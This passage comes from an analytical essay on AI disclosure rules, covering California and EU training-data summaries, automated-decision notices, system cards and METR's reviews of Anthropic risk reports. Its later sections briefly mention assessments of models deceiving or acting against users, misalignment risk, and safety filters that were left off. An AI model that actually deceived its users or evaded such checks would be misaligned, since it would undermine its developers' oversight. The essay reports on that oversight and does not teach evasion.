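There is still a good case for the labels. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot or takes advice from a voice on the phone has an interest in knowing whether it is AI, even if the knowledge doesn't change their mind. A clear duty also lets regulators act against companies that pass off AI as human, without having to prove that anyone lost money. And the notice doesn't have to work every time, because a person who already knows that a shop's helpdesk is a chatbot loses little by ignoring the notice on the tenth visit. Fatigue is a bigger problem for deepfake labels,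 because each video is a new case and viewers may have stopped noticing the labels by the time they see a video that matters.

### Notices before automated decisions

California's rule on automated decisions is much more likely to produce long text. Under the state's privacy regulations, a business must give people a notice before it uses automated technology to make a significant decision about them, such as whether they get a loan, a home, a job or medical care. The rule applies when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

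The notice must explain the technology's specific purpose, the right to opt out, and the right to learn how the business used the technology in one's own case. It must also explain what kind of output the system produces, which categories of personal information affect it, how the business uses it, and what happens to people who opt out. If an exception to the opt-out applies, the business must explain the exception instead.

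Like Article 13 of the GDPR, this rule lists what a notice must contain and requires plain language but prescribes no form, so companies will probably respond as they did to Article 13. Businesses may also withhold trade secrets, which makes vague descriptions easier to defend. They may cover several systems in one notice, so a large employer could have a single document on hiring, pay and promotion, most of it irrelevant to any one reader.

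These notices might stay shorter than privacy policies because each covers a particular kind of decision and reaches people when they have something at stake, such as a job application. An applicant has more reason to read a page about how software will rank them than a website visitor has to read the site's whole policy. But many applicants need the job too much to withdraw, and the regulations let employers who meet certain conditions refuse opt-outs in some hiring decisions.

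Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, took a similar approach and added a second notice. A company would have had to tell people before a high-risk system helped make an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, the company would also have had to give the main reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, before any company had to comply. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how legislators design such notices than of what companies in Colorado now have to send.

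The second notice is more promising because a rejected applicant needs only the reasons in their own case, and can compare them with facts they already know. A general explanation has to cover everyone the system might assess, so its author tends to use long lists and phrases such as "may include".

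## Public summaries of training data in California and the EU

California and the EU both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Like the GDPR, both laws list what the document must cover, but companies have published very short summaries. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's generative AI systems in 268 words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, contains about 1,030 words of answers about a single model. Both are far shorter than a typical large company's privacy policy and easy enough to read, but they leave out nearly everything that would let an author or researcher identify a particular source.

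### What the two laws require

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before they release or substantially modify a generative AI system, and the summary must cover twelve topics. The law applies to systems released since January 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the current text.

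AB 2013 prescribes no form, so companies have used different ones. QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data*, for instance, is a list of questions and answers. The law also names no enforcement agency, sets no penalty and has no exemption for trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out. The likely route is California's Unfair Competition Law, under which Shen and colleagues put the penalty at up to $2,500 per violation. Enforcement isn't a dead letter, though. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

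The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, using an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The six-page form has tick boxes and text fields, and covers the model, the sources of its data and how the provider processed that data. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. For large companies, the maximum fine is the same as under Article 50, based on the figures in REVERA's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*.

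### What companies disclosed

The table compares OpenAI's two documents with California's twelve topics. The EU form doesn't cover all twelve topics, so a gap in the last column isn't necessarily a breach.

| Topic in AB 2013 | OpenAI's California statement | OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Broad groups, no names | Common Crawl, otherwise broad groups |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | To help it understand language and the world | Some explanation for synthetic and commissioned data |
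| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, and ranges for other media |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | The same, with a description of each |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | May include copyrighted data | No direct answer |
| Bought or licensed | "Partner with third parties" | Neither "yes" nor "no" |
| Personal information | May include it | Filters reduce it |
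| Aggregate consumer information | May include it | Not mentioned |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" | Filtering, removal of duplicates, screening for illegal content |
| Collection period | About 2018 to the present | March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled data |
| First use in development | 2021 | Not given |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, with three of the models that made it |

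The California statement touches on eleven of the twelve topics, but it doesn't make clear whether OpenAI bought or licensed data, since "partner" could mean either or neither. OpenAI writes only that its data "may" include copyrighted material and personal information, although the law requires it to state whether it does. The problem is vague or missing information rather than difficult prose, since the sentences average about 21 words, compared with 27 in the privacy policies Wagner studied.

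The EU summary is more informative. It names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and GPTBot, OpenAI's own program for collecting them. But OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as "region-specific portals", where the form calls for the most relevant domain names crawled. For the latest date of data collection, OpenAI writes that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026. Read literally, that doesn't rule out later data.

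OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) has almost the same wording. For both models, OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, images, audio and video, so readers can't tell from the ranges whether one model used more data than the other. But OpenAI dates its crawled data from about 2018 for GPT-5.5 and from March 2013 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI didn't exist until 2015, so the oldest material presumably came from someone else's archive, though the summary doesn't explain this.

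Shen and colleagues found that Google's California statement covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief text. Google acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal or aggregate consumer information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic, including how it acquired and processed data. The researchers concluded that none of the three statements was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

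Many developers had apparently been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, and Goodwin (2026) expects them to base their own statements on those two companies' statements. Such copying would help keep the statements short, although it helped make privacy policies longer because the policy generators' standard texts were long.

### Compliance with the EU template

The largest providers published little until the Commission could fine them. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of their training data, far less detailed than the template requires. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) reported finding no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

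Several summaries then appeared just before the August deadline. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July, 97 days after the model reached the EU market, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July, more than seven months after Gemini 3 came out. Google completed its Gemma 4 summary on 31 July. OpenAI had the summary for GPT-6 Astra ready the day before release. The inspection model would predict the rush before the deadline, because an official can spot a missing document at once.

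Coverage has improved since then. As of August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 public summaries and counted 20 as still missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The lab has since found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also cites a press report that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

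Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the quality of the four summaries they found in January, plus a similar document from Microsoft, scoring them on 242 points of clarity, completeness and accessibility. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, at 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about data sources was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft hadn't labelled the document as an EU summary, so may not have meant it as one.

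The scores in the middle are less reliable. The researchers write that the overall score is the average of the section scores, but their figures don't match this. Averaging the section scores for usefulness would lower Hugging Face's SmolLM3 from 86% to 70% and raise the Polish model Bielik from 71% to 83%. Apertus would still come first and Phi-4 last. The evaluators worked only from the documents, so a high score doesn't show that the answers are true.

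AI Accountability Lab's August study found that no provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly calls for domains. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers either. The fixed form evidently got companies to write more than California's list did, but it didn't get them to disclose the most sensitive information.

### Why the summaries are short and vague

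AB 2013 produced summaries of a few paragraphs and Article 13 of the GDPR produced policies of thousands of words, although each law lists twelve required items. The difference in length is partly due to the kind of item. Six of California's topics begin with "whether", and three more need only a number or a date. A privacy policy also has to explain people's rights and how to use them.

The wording of AB 2013 also became less demanding as the bill moved through the legislature. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), as introduced in January 2024, called for "a description of each dataset", including its source or owner and the dates of its first and last use. By June, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the bill called for high-level summaries. The final version lists twice as many topics as the original, but a developer can try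 to cover all its data with one answer per topic.

Legislators made that change to protect trade secrets. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that a developer's choice of datasets may itself be proprietary, and that too much detail could let competitors infer what went into a model. But the firm also argues that one collective summary may defeat the law's purpose. A list of sources gives readers little information if it doesn't show which datasets came from which source.

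Copyright is the other reason for caution. A company that leaves something out of a privacy policy risks a fine, while adding a sentence usually costs it nothing. But adding a sentence to a training data summary could lead to a lawsuit if it names a collection of pirated books. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. US copyright law normally allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work, so a statement that helped prove four infringements could cost more than a $2,500 penalty. The EU's fines are high enough to change this calculation, but the Commission would have to show that a vague answer isn't "sufficiently detailed".

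A vague summary protects a company mainly before a lawsuit, because people who don't know whether the company used their work are less likely to sue. Once a suit has begun, a court can order the company to show its training data to the plaintiffs. A federal court has already allowed authors suing OpenAI to inspect training data.

It is hard to tell from a summary whether a company feared competitors or lawsuits, since either would lead it to write "publicly available data". Google acknowledged copyrighted material in general, which most people already assumed, so the names of sources seem to be the sensitive part. Developers of open models with less to hide have named far more sources.

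### xAI's constitutional challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training data law. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes its property without compensation, and is too vague to follow.

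On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues (PPC Land, 2026). He treated the disclosures as likely commercial speech, which US law protects less strongly than other speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it would probably win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

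xAI wants the appeal judges to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its rule is closely tailored to a compelling interest. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling on that basis could endanger nearly any disclosure law, whether or not it concerns AI. A win for xAI on its property or vagueness argument would threaten other laws less. A lawyer who filed a brief supporting California told Transformer that the courts would probably side with the state.

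California argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to reveal. xAI has published a statement that, like OpenAI's, names broad groups of data. California's argument may win the case, but it would make it awkward for the state to demand much more detail later. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The statute doesn't settle this, because it introduces its twelve topics with "including, but not limited to", a phrase lobbyists objected to while the bill was before the legislature.

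### Shen and colleagues' three gaps

Shen and colleagues argue that training data laws would fall short even if companies complied. They first identify a specification gap between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their name and likeness would need to query the training data and get a yes or no, which no current law requires. A statement that the data "may include personal information" doesn't help them, since that is true of almost any large model.

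The rules are hard to enforce because they require companies to disclose more than anyone can verify. A laboratory can test food to check its label, but nobody can test a finished language model to check a summary of its training data in the same way. A model may never reproduce a book it was trained on, and it can produce a passage that was not in its training data by combining fragments of other texts. Even an inspector who has the training data can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

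Finally, an accurate disclosure may change nothing, which the researchers call the impact gap. If every good model trained on most of the public web, customers who object have no alternative. Companies can also disclose too much. After the US required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because producers were unlikely to be punished for declaring it unnecessarily. Similarly, a company can safely say that its training data "may include copyrighted material", whether or not a given dataset does.

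The first two gaps are easy to see in the published summaries. The third is more of a prediction, which the researchers support mainly with examples from other fields. AB 2013 had only just taken effect when they wrote, so it was too early to measure whether it had changed anyone's behaviour.

### Who can use the summaries

California's legislators wanted people to make informed choices between AI products. The statements published so far are of little use for that, because most describe the same broad groups of data. But Blankvoort and colleagues note that Bria AI, which makes image models, reports training only on licensed data. A design agency worried about copyright could choose Bria for that reason, though it would have to trust the company's claim.

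A summary can help authors look for their work in the training data, but it rarely lets them confirm that the work was used. A writer who learns that GPT-6 Astra trained on text from Common Crawl can search that archive for their own website. But the archive consists of many separate crawls, and OpenAI doesn't identify which ones it used or what it filtered out. The crawler's name is more useful to website owners, who can use it to opt out of future crawling by GPTBot. Summaries that list public datasets by name, as SmolLM3's does, give authors much more to check.

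Researchers have other uses for the information. AI researchers supporting California in the xAI case argued that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the questions used to test it, so its score exaggerates its ability. Collection dates can rule this out if the test is newer than all the data, but a broad description of the data can't show that it happened. OpenAI's EU summary also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, which could help researchers study whether models pass on their errors. But Maynard writes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that collecting the summaries taught him more about the regulation than about the models.

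Regulators probably gain the most, particularly in the EU. The EU summaries share a template, so officials can quickly find empty boxes and evasive answers, as the Dublin researchers did, and ask the company to explain. They can also compare one summary with the next and ask, for example, why OpenAI's crawled data now goes back to 2013. California's officials would first have to work out which part of each text covers which topic.

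The summaries do little for ordinary consumers, but they could still be useful. They would need to be far more detailed to serve authors properly. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative opposed a requirement in California to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training dataset.

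An itemised list would be vastly longer than any privacy policy, but its length wouldn't matter much if authors could search it for their own names. They could then find out whether their work was used in training, which they can't do with current summaries. They still couldn't find out how much their work had influenced the model's output, and none of the proposals examined in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* would require developers to disclose that.

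## Technical and safety documents from AI developers

AI companies also write long documents for specialists, such as regulators, firms that build products on a model, and outside researchers who check its safety. Because these specialists read such documents as part of their work, length is less of a problem for them than missing information. Much of what companies write for regulators never becomes public.

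### Who sees which document

| Document | Main reader | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI) | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Documentation for firms that build on a model (Article 53 and Annex XII) | Those firms | Not required |
| Safety framework and model reports (EU code of practice) | EU AI Office | Summaries, in some cases |
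| Instructions for use of high-risk systems (Article 13) | Deployers | Partly, through a planned EU database |
| Safety framework and transparency reports (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act) | Anyone | Yes, with redactions |
| Summaries of risks from internal use (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Besides the public summary of training data, it requires two sets of documentation. The set for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, covers the model's design and size, how the provider trained and tested it, and how much computing power and energy that took. The set for firms that build on the model mainly covers what the model can and can't do and how to connect it to other software. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to write either set unless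 the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, combines the two sets in one form. Each entry shows which readers are entitled to the answer, and many have a recommended length of a few hundred words at most. The recommended lengths make brevity easy to check, unlike in privacy policies.

Models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, also need safety documents. A company that follows the code sends the AI Office a framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, and a report applying that framework to each model. It has to publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders therefore have no way to tell how long the EU's most important safety documents are.

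Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. EU lawmakers have postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

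The instructions seem the most likely of these documents to grow as privacy policies did. Article 13 lists what they must contain and requires the information to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but prescribes no form. A provider also has a legal reason to add warnings, since it can blame a deployer who ignored one. But the deployer is a business customer that has to run the system, so it can complain to its supplier about a useless manual or buy from someone else. Visitors to a website have much less influence over its privacy policy.

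California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

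New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. That makes the published promises more credible, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that commits a company to "appropriate safeguards" is nearly impossible to break, just as a privacy policy that mentions sharing data "as needed" is hard to prove false.

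### How system cards grew

Developers publish reports called system cards with their models, so the public can at least measure how long these reports are. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models have become several times longer.

| Models covered | Published | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 |
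| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 210 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 240 |

Page counts are a crude measure because charts and layout take up different amounts of space in different cards, but a change from 40 pages to 120 within three months is too large to come from formatting alone.

The law can't have caused that jump, which came before the EU's documentation duties applied. Those duties also don't require a public system card. California was the first to require developers to publish anything similar, starting in January 2026. By then the cards had almost quadrupled in length, which was a little over half of their total growth in pages by April.

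SB 53 may have contributed to the growth since then, but a few pages would cover everything it requires documents to include. Pressure other than legal requirements may have mattered earlier. In July 2023, Anthropic and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on the abilities, limits and risks of significant new models, but that promise doesn't explain a jump in 2025.

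A better explanation is that Anthropic had more to report. The May 2025 card added a long assessment of whether the models would deceive or act against their users, and another of the models' possible welfare. A few new subjects also accounted for much of the text added to companies' annual reports, but new rules had introduced those subjects, whereas Anthropic chose most of its own.

Other developers have followed different patterns. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was about 60 pages long in March 2023, and its card for GPT-5 was about the same length in August 2025. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from April 2025, was about six pages long. Privacy policies grew across whole industries when the GDPR took effect, whereas the length of a system card seems to depend much more on the company.

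### What the longer documents leave out

Longer system cards haven't made the industry more transparent overall, judging by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the index, researchers at Stanford and other universities count how many of 100 items each AI company discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

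| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The researchers changed the companies and the items between editions, so the fall in the average score doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Differences that large within one edition are more reliable than changes over time.

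Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Anthropic's system cards tripled in length and its score fell by five points. Even if stricter criteria explain the whole fall, the extra pages did little to raise the score. This is probably because a developer can add eighty pages of safety tests without answering any questions about training data, computing power or the model's effects on the market, the subjects companies disclosed least about in 2025. The index also counts each item once and gives no extra credit for a very thorough test, so a developer can publish an excellent account of safety and still score low.

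### Whether length harms expert readers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a separate report on the risks from all its models, including one it hadn't released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, takes up more than 60 pages, according to the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

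At 250 words a minute, and assuming 400 words a page, the whole report takes about five hours to read. That is far too long for a consumer but manageable for someone whose job is to follow AI safety. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains about having another 186 pages to read every so often, but adds that almost all of it is new. He had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have withheld. Much of the text in privacy policies, by contrast, comes from templates or repeats another section. As with annual reports, experts get more from new, specific text than from repetition.

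Length can still hide important facts from professionals in a hurry. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that most journalists missed the most serious item in Anthropic's report. They led with the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment, which had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic disclosed in Section 4 that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Whether this was the most serious item is a matter of judgement, and one journalist did find it. A shorter report might have left it out.

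Software can help people read these documents, as it does with privacy policies. A language model can, for example, search 186 pages for anything about biological weapons. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review its misalignment assessment and included the review. Another company's model would be a better choice for a reader who wants an independent opinion.

### How the August report described AI's effect on research

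The more serious problem with the August report concerned a short, readable statement. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

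Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa's comparison of the two versions, Anthropic's central estimate in the private one was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

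The public statement was true of that indicator, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough for a gap of 0.03 to be meaningful. Readers of the public version learned which side of the threshold Anthropic's best guess fell on, but not that it was very close to the threshold. Readability formulas and word counts would not detect this kind of understatement.

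METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low and concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation and saw none of the redacted evidence, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had probably crossed it.

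METR (2026) had already objected in May that the equivalent section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the section's use of a staff survey, because people answer such surveys unreliably, and pointed out that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. METR wrote this second version to take account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. An expert reader can evidently get a company to revise a document, which hardly any reader of a privacy policy could do.

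### What METR could publish

METR depends on Anthropic for access, and the terms have varied. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

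| METR's text | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Company answers, scores on 212 benchmarks, one interview, ten working days of testing | Could edit, with METR's approval |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Review of the section on automated research, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
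| Assessment of research speed, November | The same internal data | Redacted most of the key evidence |

The last of these is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

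The remaining evidence supports the conclusion much less firmly. Brinsa recounts that METR's main public calculation, which uses an index combining many benchmark scores, gives a speed-up of about 1.9. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. A sceptical reader could therefore accept every published number and still doubt that research had sped up much. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

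METR handled the redactions about as well as it could. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Ordinary system cards don't include a list of what is missing. SB 53 takes a similar step by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions, though they are describing their own omissions.

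### Readers who can ask questions

A group of European lawyers and accountability scholars, writing about the draft AI Act, distinguished disclosure from communication as forms of transparency. Disclosure lets outsiders see the original documents or data. In communication, whoever holds the information prepares an account of it and so decides what to include. The group argued that the draft relied too heavily on communication. A system card is communication, while METR's access to internal data is closer to disclosure.

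These scholars argue that ordinary citizens don't have to understand the documents. Journalists and researchers can raise the alarm, and then a regulator, court or parliament has to question the company and impose consequences if the answers are poor. If nothing happens, the scholars blame the weakness of those bodies, not transparency. That defence is a little too convenient, because it could excuse almost any useless disclosure. But it does identify the powers METR lacks, since METR can ask questions and publish criticism but can't fine Anthropic or compel it to answer.

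A British parliamentary committee tried to fill part of this gap by asking Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. On 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

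Byrne makes a good distinction, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has endorsed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought it was worth accepting them to get the report.

Checking a developer's report takes much longer than reading it, although the usual objection to relying on regulators is that they don't have enough staff to read what companies send them. The August report takes about five hours to read, whereas METR had access to Anthropic's data and researchers for eleven weeks to examine essentially one question. If ten developers each filed two reports a year, and checking each one properly took a team eleven weeks, a regulator would need between four and five teams working all year. That is a lot for a state emergency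 office but not for the EU, provided it can hire people AI companies also want to hire.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could examine each one. The inspection model assumed that the regulator audits every firm, which was unrealistic for privacy policies. Germany's data protection authorities could never audit tens of thousands of websites, and the evidence that bigger budgets helped them was weak.

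The AI Office is in the best position to do so, since it can demand documents and fine companies that supply false ones. But companies' duties under EU law mainly cover models they put on the market, and the speed-up that METR studied comes partly from models used only inside Anthropic. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, and requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks. The companies write those summaries themselves, and the public can't read them.
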